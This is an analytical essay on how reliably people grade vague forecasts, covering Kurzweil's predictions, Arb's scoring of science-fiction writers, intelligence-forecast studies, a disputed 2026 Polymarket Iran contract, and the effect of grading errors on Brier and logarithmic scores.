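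An unusually large share of graders, more than 46%, chose "cannot decide" for a third statement, which predicted that people would have "fully recognized" by the forecast date that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that scientists had known much of this long before 1999, so graders may have been unsure whether it could count as a prediction that came true.

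Only five statements received the same grade from everyone who judged them, and all five were marked false. Each was about virtual reality or projected images, for example that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, or that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The statements use vague words like "routinely" and "widely", but the technology in 2019 was so far from what Kurzweil described that it didn't matter where graders set the threshold for those words. Agreement on these statements is therefore weak evidence that the same people would agree on a closer case.

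Graders did not agree as strongly on any true prediction. The one they rated most accurate, "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue", averaged 1.3, so at least a few people rated it something other than "true".

The unanimous statements also help to rule out the possibility that some graders used the scale backwards. Before the grading, a commenter warned that at least one volunteer would probably forget that 1 meant true, and Armstrong planned to check for this by looking at statements with near-consensus. Anyone who had reversed the whole scale would have marked the five virtual-reality statements as true, so it seems that none of the 24 people who graded the full list reversed it, unless Armstrong had already corrected their answers.

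### How reliable is one grader?

An average standard deviation of 0.97 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the statements themselves differ. Graders who disagreed that much could still broadly separate Kurzweil's true predictions from his false ones if the predictions ranged from obviously true to obviously false, but they could barely do so if all the predictions were borderline.

We can estimate this from the overall split of verdicts. According to a commenter on Armstrong's results, about 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 50% false. (The total is 99% because of rounding.) This gives an average verdict of about 3.8 and a variance across all verdicts of about 2.14.

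Some of this variance comes from differences between statements and the rest from differences between graders of the same statement. The square of 0.97 is 0.94, and the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so the variance within statements was at least 0.94. The reliability of a single grader is the share that remains:

reliability ≤ 1 − 0.94 / 2.14 = 0.56

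Differences between the predictions accounted for at most about 56% of the variation in verdicts, and the rest came from who was grading or from chance. That share, 0.56, is a rough upper bound on the version of Krippendorff's alpha that weights disagreements by squared distance, and it is below the usual minimum of 0.667.

The true reliability is probably lower. Five statements had a standard deviation of zero, so the other 100 must have averaged about 1.02, which reduces the bound to 0.54. If the standard deviations typically differed from their average by 0.4, plausible given their range of 0 to 1.7, reliability would be about 0.49.

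The calculation uses rounded percentages and treats the five options as equally spaced. Calculating an exact figure would require the individual verdicts, which Armstrong released in an anonymized spreadsheet. *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, a follow-up post, gives the average, the standard deviation and the share of "cannot decide" answers for every statement.

Two graders picked at random would typically differ by about 1.4 points on the same statement (the square root of twice 0.94), somewhat more than the distance between "true" and "weakly true". If their verdicts were unrelated to the statement, they would typically differ by about 2.1 points.

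The average of many graders' scores is much more stable than one person's score. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders' scores as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one grader's scores. If r is 0.5, the average from 29 graders has a reliability of 0.97, and the average from three has 0.75. So another 29 volunteers from the same forum would probably rank Kurzweil's predictions in much the same order. They could also repeat the same mistakes, because averaging doesn't remove errors the graders share.

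### Studies that filtered or sharpened the predictions

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts that Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. These forecasts were less vague than Stratfor's. The analysts generally tried to be specific and, in internal versions of their reports, attached a numerical probability to most forecasts. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

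Two experts from outside the analysts' division graded separate sets of forecasts, plus a shared set of 50 to check their agreement. They agreed on 90% of the shared forecasts. With only 50 forecasts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so this result doesn't firmly establish that the Canadian graders agreed more often than Lehner's.

If those 50 verdicts were yes-or-no answers, and the events happened about as often as in the full study, 90% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.79, compared with an estimated 0.56 for Lehner's graders. But the experts could also answer "partial occurrence", "partial nonoccurrence" or "unknown", and the article doesn't explain how these answers counted towards the 90%.

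Even these forecasts often lacked a clear outcome. Graders could clearly tell whether the predicted event had happened for 1,562 (80.4%) of the 1,943 with a numerical probability. The rest were usually hard to code because their wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. Mandel and Barnes left them out of their main analysis, so their accuracy results cover only the clearer four-fifths.

Almost the same share of forecasts lacked a firm outcome in the Canadian study (20%) as in Lehner's (21%), even though the Canadian analysts wrote more precisely. The grading rules probably explain part of this. Lehner's team counted a hesitant "I tend to think that it occurred" as a yes, while the Canadian graders could put a doubtful case in one of the partial categories. Under the Canadian rules, more of Lehner's events would probably have had no firm outcome.

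Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. To make them gradable, they removed statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and reworded the rest for clarity. They counted a technology as available if a working system had passed its tests and demonstrations, if someone was selling it, or if anyone was using it in operations, even experimentally.

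Ten senior US Army scientists then graded 81 statements, skipping any outside their expertise. They gave 637 verdicts, about eight per statement, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Kott and Perconti describe the graders' agreement as high, but the text of their article gives no figure for it.

Individual verdicts were published for three statements. Eight experts graded a prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew on board. Six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. Seven graded a prediction about tilt-rotor aircraft, which can turn their rotors to fly like either a helicopter or an airplane. Six gave it 0.5 and one gave it 0. So the experts sometimes disagreed even with a written threshold and the vaguest statements removed. For many other statements, they all gave the same verdict.

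When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing verdict, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. Afterward, 71 of the 81 statements had a final grade of exactly 0 or 1. It is hard to tell from those grades alone which statements the experts had disputed.

A review by a single person can't measure agreement between graders. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu (2022) graded several well-known futurists and gave Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, compared with 30% and 42% from the two volunteer groups. This gap doesn't show how often Luu would have disagreed with a volunteer about the same sentence, because accuracy scores also depend on which predictions a reviewer includes and how they divide them into statements.

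### Carefully worded questions

For comparison, Metaculus, where people write questions to be graded, has historically annulled about 8% of them. That figure may include some clear questions that lacked evidence, because Metaculus gave those the same label as unclear questions until 2023.

So careful writing doesn't eliminate undecidable questions, although 8% is well below the roughly 20% in the two intelligence studies. Volunteers grading Kurzweil's 2019 predictions answered "cannot decide" only 10% of the time, even though those predictions were much vaguer than a typical Metaculus question.

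The share of predictions without a verdict is therefore a poor measure of vagueness. Most people choose a meaning for a word like "everywhere" and answer, often confidently, so the vagueness becomes visible only when someone else grades the same statement. An annulment rate has the same limitation, because it counts the questions that Metaculus decided were defective and doesn't show how often an independent grader would have reached a different verdict on the other 92%.

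### The measurements side by side

Researchers have published very few measurements of how often people disagree about vague predictions. Only three of the five grading projects in the table have a figure for agreement on individual predictions, and Mandel and Barnes's figure covers just 50 forecasts. Of the three, only Lehner's gives percent agreement for predictions that nobody had filtered or rewritten for clarity. The table includes Metaculus for comparison.

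| Source | Predictions | Graders per prediction | Agreement | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehner and colleagues | 237 events from 14 documents, vague wording kept | 2, sometimes 3 | 79% when both gave a verdict | 21% of events |
| Armstrong, predictions for 2009 | 172 vague statements | About 3 in the first group, usually 1 in the second | No figure; 42% true in one group, 30% in the other | 12% and 13% of verdicts |
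| Armstrong, predictions for 2019 | 105 vague statements | About 29 | Average standard deviation 0.97; reliability at most about 0.56 | 10% of verdicts |
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,943 forecasts with numerical probabilities | 1, but 2 for a sample of 50 | 90% on the sample | 20% of forecasts |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements, vaguest removed | 4 to 10 | Described as high, no figure | No figure |
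| Metaculus | Questions written to be resolvable | The platform decides | No figure | About 8% of questions annulled |

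## Why graders disagree

Graders disagree about vague predictions because the wording is unclear, they find different evidence, some read more generously than others and, sometimes, they have something to gain from the grade. Researchers have directly tested only one cause, hindsight. The evidence for the others comes mostly from individual disputes, which show that a cause can divide graders but not how often it does. To test unclear wording directly, for instance, researchers could give half the graders a definition of "routinely" and compare how often the graders in each half agreed with one another. None of the grading projects described so far did this.

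### Arb Research's scoring of three science fiction writers

Some of the best-documented grading disputes concern predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions from the three writers' nonfiction. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of that nonfiction, searched them for predictions and had contractors score the ones it found.

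Arb's scale gave 2 points to a prediction that was "unambiguously right", 1 to one that was "ambiguous or near miss" and 0 to one that was "unambiguously wrong", according to Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. Arb also used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Accuracy without the middle category | Accuracy if the middle category counts as wrong |
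|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb's scale gave the same middle score to clear predictions that narrowly failed and to predictions nobody could interpret. Karnofsky left that category out when calculating accuracy. Dan Luu, the reviewer who gave Kurzweil 7%, objected that a near miss is still a miss. Luu's objection holds for the clear predictions, but it would be unfair to count the others as wrong, so neither calculation handles the whole category properly.

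Karnofsky reports one verdict per prediction and no agreement rate, and says he didn't always agree with the scores. However, Arb offered $5 for each cell of its spreadsheet it changed in response to criticism. Readers took up the offer publicly, and some of the resulting arguments show exactly where two people disagreed about a sentence.

### Quantity words

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most people would own more than one personal computer. Luu answered no if "most people" is taken literally, but probably yes for people in about the top tenth by wealth in rich countries. Armstrong had told the volunteers grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to assume the predictions were about the United States. A grader who applied that rule here and counted a smartphone as a computer could reasonably have said yes.

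"Most" means more than half, so graders only have to decide which people to count, but "routinely" and "widely" have no such fixed threshold.

Leaving out the quantity word can cause just as much disagreement. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use eyeglasses with built-in computer displays. If a single user is enough, the prediction was true, but it was already true in 1999, when pilots had head-mounted displays. Luu rejected that reading and marked the prediction wrong. Kurzweil also predicted that people could give their computers spoken commands. Luu marked this one right because it was technically possible in 2009, although it worked poorly and Luu thought the prediction was wrong in spirit. The word "could" partly justifies treating the two differently, but another grader might have applied the same standard to both and disagreed with Luu about one of them.

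### Unclear scope

The most detailed argument about Arb's scores was between a reader and the Arb team member who had collected the data. It started over three sentences from a 1949 essay by Heinlein.

Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb took this to mean travel by large numbers of people and marked the prediction wrong. The reader thought that someone writing eight years before the first satellite could have meant any space travel. That would make Heinlein right, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

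Arb's data collector replied with the lines before the prediction, in which a husband tells his wife that when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane, she'll go to the Moon and like it. The reader found a copy of the essay and accepted that the context considerably favored the mass-travel reading, though Heinlein could still have claimed the literal meaning. Arb kept its verdict.

A phrase can seem clear when someone writes it and become ambiguous later, when only part of what it suggested comes true. Few readers in 1949 would have had reason to ask whether "space travel" meant astronauts or tourists. The distinction matters now because governments went on to send astronauts into space, while ordinary people did not go.

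Heinlein also predicted that "all aircraft will be controlled by a giant radar net", run across the continent by an electronic "brain". Arb's spreadsheet lists this as right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post. The reader thought Heinlein meant that a central computer would actively control the planes, so marked it wrong.

Arb's data collector agreed that "right" was a mistake. The team had noticed it earlier but had corrected the wrong copy of the data. Arb changed the verdict to "ambiguous", but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss, so it had now received all three possible scores. The reader had the better case, because Heinlein wrote "all" and "controlled", and in 2022 human pilots were still flying airliners under the direction of human controllers.

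**Interplanetary travel.** In the third sentence, Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's door "C.O.D.", and he added, "It's yours when you pay for it." C.O.D. stands for cash on delivery, which means the customer pays when the goods arrive. Arb's data collector took it to mean that trips would be so cheap and ordinary that nobody would have to pay in advance. On that reading, "you" is a consumer, and the prediction was wrong.

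The reader thought "you" meant society, which could have interplanetary travel as soon as it was willing to fund it. At first, this seemed to make the prediction correct. In a 1965 commentary on the essay, Heinlein wrote that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high", which supports the reader's interpretation because governments were paying. But the reader noticed that this also counts against Heinlein, because people were already paying and nobody has traveled to another planet.

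Arb kept this verdict too. By the end, the reader was also leaning toward "wrong" but still rejected Arb's interpretation. Their verdicts would count as a match in an agreement rate, even though they were grading two different claims.

### Compound claims

A sentence can contain several predictions, and the score depends on whether the grader separates them. Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers and marked the whole prediction wrong because the list used "and". A grader who split the sentence into four predictions would have given Kurzweil one out of four.

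Luu did the same with Kurzweil's prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be widely used by 2019. Neural networks clearly were, so a grader who split the sentence could have marked half of it right.

This rule is hard to apply consistently. Kurzweil also predicted that translation machines would be much better by 2019 and that people would routinely use them in conversation. Luu marked this prediction right, citing only the machines' improvement. A grader who required both parts to be true would have had to decide what "routinely" meant, and might well have marked the prediction wrong.

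Graders can also disagree about whether a sentence makes a prediction at all. Arb gave its top score to a passage claiming that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu wouldn't have graded it, since an event that "may well" happen can fail to happen without making the writer wrong. Arb gave the same score to a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sports, and Luu considered those questions ungradable too. Luu's stricter rule doesn't always lower a forecaster's score, because it excludes some failures as well as easy successes.

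Whoever divides a text into separate predictions makes part of the grading decision before anyone looks for evidence. If a study gives every grader the same list of predictions, it doesn't measure how much they would disagree about dividing the text.

### Deadlines

Most of the predictions Arb found had no clear date. Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This makes it possible to grade a large collection, but a prediction that just hasn't come true yet can be graded as wrong.

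A reader asked why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years, which seemed much wilder than his other predictions. Arb's data collector checked the book and found that most of its predictions were about 2000, but the passage on space cities gave no date more precise than the year 3000. Arb moved the prediction to its list of predictions that nobody could resolve yet.

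Forecasters can also benefit from a loose deadline. Kurzweil's 127 successes included 12 predictions he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. If those count as misses, his score falls from 86% to 78%.

Vague dates leave even more room for disagreement. Wikipedia listed some of Kurzweil's predictions under the "early 2000s", including one that intelligent answering machines would routinely question callers and judge how important each call was. Because the list put these predictions before those for 2010, Luu inferred a deadline well before 2010 and marked this one wrong. Luu added that such machines arguably existed by 2022, so a grader who thought "early 2000s" meant the first few decades of the century could have marked it right.

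### Different evidence

The argument over Heinlein's space travel prediction began partly because one person had read the whole passage and the other had seen only a single line, so they had different evidence about what he meant. Most of their disagreement about that sentence went away once both had the text. Reading the same essay did much less to settle their argument about "C.O.D.", so that disagreement was mainly about language.

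Graders may also stop searching at different points. Luu left three of Kurzweil's predictions, two on nanotechnology and one on personal flying vehicles, as "unknown" because finding the answers didn't seem worth the effort. A grader who searched longer may well have found them.

Sometimes the evidence arrives after the deadline. On Polymarket, a website for betting on yes-or-no questions, people could bet in 2026 on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before May 31. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) recounts that some traders argued it had, although the company revealed the sale only in a later regulatory filing. Polymarket's final answer was no. If the traders were right about the sale, graders could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts, depending on whether they thought the rules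 required a sale or public evidence of one by the deadline.

### Charity toward the forecaster

Some graders give credit for the parts of a prediction that came true, while others require every detail to be right. Asimov predicted in 1964 that visitors to the 2014 World's Fair would watch life-size ballet inside a slowly turning transparent cube. There was no such fair, and Arb marked the prediction wrong. One reader wanted to call it a near miss because shops sold 3D televisions around that time. Another pointed out that a virtual-reality headset could already show a life-size ballerina. Arb's data collector answered that Asimov had described a display that people could view from every side, which 3D televisions couldn't offer.

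The readers gave Asimov credit for what the technology did, while Arb graded the device he had described. Taken far enough, the readers' approach can count almost any prediction as correct. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted an accounting system in which wealth was really energy, and some of his admirers say he foresaw Bitcoin because mining bitcoins uses electricity. Luu listened to the interview and found that Bitcoin was nothing like the system Fuller had described.

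The same grader can give the same predictions different scores depending on how charitable the grading rule is. Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Graded as written, they scored 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. With credit for being roughly right about the direction of events, they scored between 7 and 8, or 78% to 89%. The more charitable rule raised the score by at least 28 percentage points, though nine predictions from one person are too few to establish the usual size of the effect.

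A grader can also be strict about some things and lenient about others. Patrick Dixon, a futurist, predicted in 1998 that software would always contain bugs, because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new computer chips. Luu thought the prediction was correct but the explanation was wrong. Luu was generally strict but gave futurists credit in such cases. A grader who required the right explanation would have scored them even lower.

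### Hindsight

Knowing what happened could change how a grader reads a prediction. Lehner's team tested one version of this and found no sign of it. People who read Stratfor's forecasts years later assigned probabilities that were no closer to the outcomes than those assigned at the start of the forecast period.

The early and late readers in this test had different documents. If Stratfor's forecasts were less accurate in the documents that people read late, that could have hidden an effect of hindsight. The test also covered only how people turned words such as "likely" into numbers. It didn't cover whether knowing the outcome changes what a grader thinks "backing down" or "space travel" means, which could matter more for the verdict.

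Arb's scorers also rated how difficult each prediction had been, a judgment that seems especially prone to hindsight bias. The scale ran from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prescient idea with no trend behind it. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. Arb first rated this as difficult and later reduced the rating to 3. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's correct predictions that kept a rating of 4. Someone who has grown up with mobile phones may find it hard to imagine how the idea sounded in 1964. This explanation of the disagreement is plausible but untested, because nobody asked Arb's scorers to rate predictions without knowing how they had turned out.

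Knowing the outcome can also bias how forecasters interpret their own predictions. Heinlein's 1965 commentary was useful evidence of what he had meant by "C.O.D.", but he wrote it 16 years after the essay, when astronauts had reached orbit. The reader who cited it acknowledged that Heinlein could have chosen an interpretation that made him look right.

### A stake in the result

People who grade their own predictions have a reason to be generous. Luu describes a futurist who claimed 5 successes out of 10 predictions. Most commenters in an online discussion counted 0 successes among the same predictions, and the more generous ones counted 1.

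Bias may not explain all of the disagreement. Forecasters know more than other readers about what they meant, and online critics can be unfairly harsh. A personal stake also doesn't always raise the score. Yegge thought people discussing Luu's review had been a little too generous to him.

Graders can reach very different results for the same forecaster, as they did for Kurzweil. He counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, publicized the 86% figure and cited a Wikipedia list of predictions in support. Luu graded that list and found 4 of 59 predictions correct. Including the borderline entries Luu left out would make it 7 of 62.

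| Who graded | Predictions | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Kurzweil | The same 147 | Correct only | 78% |
| Two groups of volunteers | 172 statements, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% and 30% |
| Volunteers | 105 statements, for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Volunteers | The same 105 | True only | 12% |
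| Luu | 62 Wikipedia entries, mostly for 2019 | Correct as written, borderline entries included | 11% |
| Luu | 59 of those entries | Correct as written, borderline entries left out | 7% |

Part of the gap arises because Luu and the volunteers graded different lists of predictions. Most of the entries Luu graded were about 2019, and volunteers also scored Kurzweil 6 to 18 percentage points lower for 2019 than for 2009, depending on which group's 2009 score one uses. Different grading rules explain another part. If "weakly true" doesn't count as correct, the volunteers' score for 2019 drops to 12%, which is close to Luu's. So after allowing for the lists and the rules, Luu may have been little harsher than the average volunteer.

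The gap between Kurzweil and everyone else is much larger. The target year can't explain it, because he and the first two groups of volunteers all graded predictions for 2009. Even with credit for near misses, the volunteers' scores differed from his by 44 to 56 points. He and the volunteers divided the predictions differently, which might account for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from how generously he interpreted his own words.

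Luu also recalculated the volunteers' results for 2019 by averaging the grades for each statement and counting only those whose average rounded to "true". Only 3 of the 105 statements did, which gave an even lower score of 3%. This rule is too strict to measure accuracy. If 85% of graders marked a statement true and the other 15% marked it false, its average would be 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Under the same rule, only 32 statements were rated false, so two thirds were rated neither true nor false.

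### Polymarket and the "permanent" peace deal

None of these forecasters had to write resolution criteria, and most of their graders had no money at risk. Polymarket has written rules, and its traders can lose a lot of money by misreading them, but in June 2026 they still disagreed about whether the United States and Iran had made peace. By June 15 they had traded more than $345 million on whether and when the two countries would sign a deal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

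Polymarket offered contracts with different deadlines, and each required a "permanent peace deal". The rules, as The Block quotes them, required an agreement to state that the fighting had ended or would "permanently cease", or to give some other clear sign that the peace would last. A temporary ceasefire didn't count.

The two governments then announced a memorandum of understanding in which they declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed to negotiating a final agreement within 60 days (Ynetnews, *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*). Traders who had bet on "yes" pointed to the word "permanent", while those who had bet on "no" pointed to the 60 days and to the disputes over sanctions and Iran's nuclear program that the memorandum left for later.

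Both readings are defensible. A time limit on negotiations doesn't necessarily mean that the fighting can resume when time runs out, but an agreement that promises a final agreement sounds like an interim one. Donald Trump strengthened the case for the second reading on June 17, when he told reporters that the United States would go back to dropping bombs if he didn't like the deal. By then the June 15 deadline had passed, so graders also had to decide whether his remark was evidence of what the two countries had agreed two days earlier.

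The contract for June 15 had a separate problem. Its rules, as Ynetnews reports them, required the two countries to sign an agreement by then or both announce publicly that they had signed one. Trump declared the deal "complete" on June 14, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the countries had finalized the memorandum, but Trump wasn't seen signing it until June 17. Finalizing a document isn't signing it, so "yes" looks like a grading error for June 15, even if it was defensible for later deadlines.

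#### How token holders decided

When someone proposes an outcome for a Polymarket contract, others have several hours to challenge it. If they do, the decision can pass to UMA, a separate arbitration system that runs on a cryptocurrency. Anyone who owns UMA's tokens can vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voting takes two or three days. Afterward, the winning side receives some of the tokens the losing side had committed.

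The payments reward people for voting with the majority, so they reward truthful voting, as intended, only if the majority is right. A token holder who thinks the memorandum is temporary but expects everyone else to vote "yes" has a financial reason to vote "yes" too.

The final verdict was "yes". More than 99% of the voting power was already on that side while voting was still open, even though traders remained bitterly divided. UMA's voters can discuss a case in chat rooms before they vote, and they profit from reaching the same answer, so the 99% is poor evidence of how often independent graders would have agreed.

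Critics blamed the largest token holders. Nine of them control half the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Omer Aganihu, a trader who lost about $2,300, analyzed this vote and told reporters that seven of the 565 participants held 50.3% of the votes and that all seven had voted "yes".

That concentration of power is worrying, but the seven didn't need to outvote anyone. If "yes" kept at least 99% of the total, it also had about 98% of everyone else's votes. Large holders could still have affected the result indirectly, if smaller holders guessed how the large ones would vote and followed them.

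Aganihu also linked votes for "yes" to at least three cryptocurrency wallets that had bet on "yes". UMA doesn't stop people from voting on contracts they have bet on, so some graders may have voted to win their own bets. Three wallets out of 565 voters wouldn't have changed such a lopsided result, although there may have been others that Aganihu couldn't identify.

Trading continued throughout the dispute, as 杨 reported in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, so people could bet on how the token holders would vote as well as on what the two governments had done. Trading in the June 15 contract had reached about $66 million early in the dispute and passed $120 million by June 17. The eventual total was $177 million, according to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, so most of the trading took place after the dispute began. These figures count every purchase and resale, so they exceed the amount traders stood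 to lose.

Some losing traders organized and threatened to sue. Polymarket didn't answer their complaints or reporters' questions. By then, the United States and Iran were attacking each other again, and Ynetnews considered it obvious that no final agreement had ended the war. The renewed fighting doesn't prove the verdict was wrong, because the contract was about whether the countries would sign a permanent peace deal, and countries can break a deal they called permanent.

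## What grading error does to a forecaster's score

If a forecaster gives an event a 90% probability and it happens, the Brier score is 0.01. If the grader wrongly marks the prediction false, the score is 0.81. Mistakes in the other direction help the forecaster by the same amount, so over a long list the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. The remaining error depends on how confident the forecaster was, and it can change which of two forecasters looks better.

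### Random errors

Suppose every prediction has a correct verdict and a grader gets each one wrong with the same probability e, whether or not the event happened. Take events with a true probability of q. The grader marks one true if it happened and the verdict is right, or if it didn't happen and the verdict is wrong. The share of these events that the grader marks true is therefore

r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e

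The recorded rate is always closer to 50% than the true rate. If events happen 90% of the time and 12% of verdicts are wrong, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.804.

A forecast of f then has an expected Brier score of

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecaster closest to the recorded rate gets the best score, even if someone else is closer to the true rate.

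A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For a calibrated forecaster, f equals q, and grading error raises the expected score by e(2f − 1)². The table shows the effect of a 12% error rate, the estimated rate for each of Lehner's graders.

| Calibrated forecast | Expected Brier score, perfect grading | Expected Brier score, 12% of verdicts wrong |
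|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.203 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.125 |

Grading errors hurt bold, accurate forecasters the most. A wrong verdict changes the score of a 90% forecast by 0.80 but doesn't affect a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 either way. Also, nine in ten events that deserve a 90% forecast happen, so a grader has nine times as many chances to hurt the forecaster's score by mistake as to help it.

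If a fraction e of grades are wrong, a calibrated forecaster's lead over someone who always answers 0.5 shrinks to 1 − 4e of its true size, whatever mix of probabilities the forecaster uses. An error rate of 12% removes about half of the lead. A rate of 25% removes all of it, and even someone who knew every answer in advance would score no better than someone who always answered 0.5.

### When the worse forecaster wins

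Suppose two people forecast events that each have a 90% chance of happening. One correctly says 0.9 every time, and the other says 0.8.

| Forecast | Perfect grading | 12% of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.158 |

The more accurate forecaster gets the worse score because the recorded rate, 0.804, is closer to the other forecaster's prediction. The ranking reverses once the error rate exceeds 6.25%, since at that error rate the recorded rate is 0.85, halfway between the two forecasts.

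Grading more predictions doesn't solve this. Over 50 predictions, luck could easily hide a difference of 0.009. Over about 300, the same difference is twice its standard error and looks like good evidence that the worse forecaster is better. Real contests can be about this close. The top two AI models in Bosse's comparison were 0.015 apart.

Ferro (2017) explains in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that when records contain errors, proper scores reward good forecasts of what will be recorded, which may be worse forecasts of what actually happens. If the quality of the records changes over time, the scores can also hide a real change in a forecaster's skill.

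The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is even more sensitive to errors. It uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome, so a single wrong verdict on a 100% forecast makes the average infinitely bad. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that when some verdicts are wrong, forecasters can score better under this rule by being overcautious. Their example is a forecaster who knows the true probability for every question, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, this forecaster can get a better score by never going below about 9% or above about 91%, even when they know the true probability is more extreme. The improvement is small, about 0.005 on an average score of 0.55.

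### Why Lehner's correction changed so little

Lehner and colleagues asked how much grading errors had affected their own results, and their answer was "surprisingly little". They looked mainly at calibration. Readers had given an average probability of about 0.9 to 51 events, and the final grades marked 41 of those (80.4%) true. The team corrected this figure in four steps:

1. Estimate one grader's error rate from the agreement rate, which gives 12%.
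2. Work out how often each kind of final grade is wrong. A grade that rests on one person's verdict is wrong 12% of the time. If two graders agree, both must be wrong for the grade to be wrong, which happens in 0.0144 / (0.7744 + 0.0144) = 1.8% of such cases.
3. For each kind of grade, recover the true rate from the recorded one by reversing the formula above: q = (r − e) / (1 − 2e).
4. Average the results, weighted by the number of events of each kind.

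The 80.4% became 84.2%. The rest of the calibration curve also moved very little, and the team's accuracy measures were nearly identical.

The recorded rate here happens to match the one in the example of the two forecasters. If all 51 grades had a 12% chance of being wrong, the third step would give (0.804 − 0.12) / 0.76 = 0.90, and the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. The team's correction was smaller because pairs of graders who agreed had settled many of the events. The team's corrected rate of 84.2% implies an average error rate of about 5.6%.

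At that error rate, the forecaster who says 0.9 still beats the one who says 0.8, but the lead falls from 0.010 to about 0.001. So grading error can barely change a calibration curve and still remove most of the difference between two forecasters. A reader would conclude that the forecasts were slightly overconfident whether 80% or 84% of the "90%" events happened, but a ranking can depend on a much smaller difference. Lehner's documents also contained few forecasts near 0 or 1, where grading errors affect scores the most. About 61% of the forecasts were between 0.7 and 0.9.

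The correction is probably too small. It assumes that graders make mistakes independently, which implies that 1.8% of their shared verdicts are wrong. If both graders were wrong on the same 5% of predictions, that figure would be 6.3%, just enough to reverse the ranking in the example. The single verdicts may also be less reliable than the team assumed, because they come from events on which another grader answered "I don't know", and those were probably harder than average.

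### Errors in one direction

Lehner's team also assumed that graders are equally accurate about events that happened and events that didn't. This is unlikely to be true of a grader who answers "no" whenever a search finds nothing. That grader will rarely say an event happened when it didn't, but may often miss an obscure event that did happen.

Suppose a grader misses 20% of the events that happened and makes no other mistakes. Events with a true probability of 0.6 then have a recorded rate of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Here is how two forecasters would score on them:

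| Forecast | Perfect grading | Grader misses 20% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.264 |
| 0.4 | 0.280 | 0.256 |

The forecaster who correctly thought the events were likely scores worse than one who thought they were unlikely, and even worse than one who answered 0.5 every time. Symmetric errors can't cause this reversal if the grader is right more than half the time, because they move the recorded rate toward 50% but never past it.

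One-sided errors improve some forecasters' scores. Suppose one calibrated forecaster forecasts events that are 20% likely and another forecasts events that are 80% likely. With perfect grading, both score 0.16. With this grader, the first forecaster's score improves to 0.136 and the second's worsens to 0.256. A grader who defaults to "no" therefore favors people who usually expect nothing to happen over futurists, who mostly predict that something will.

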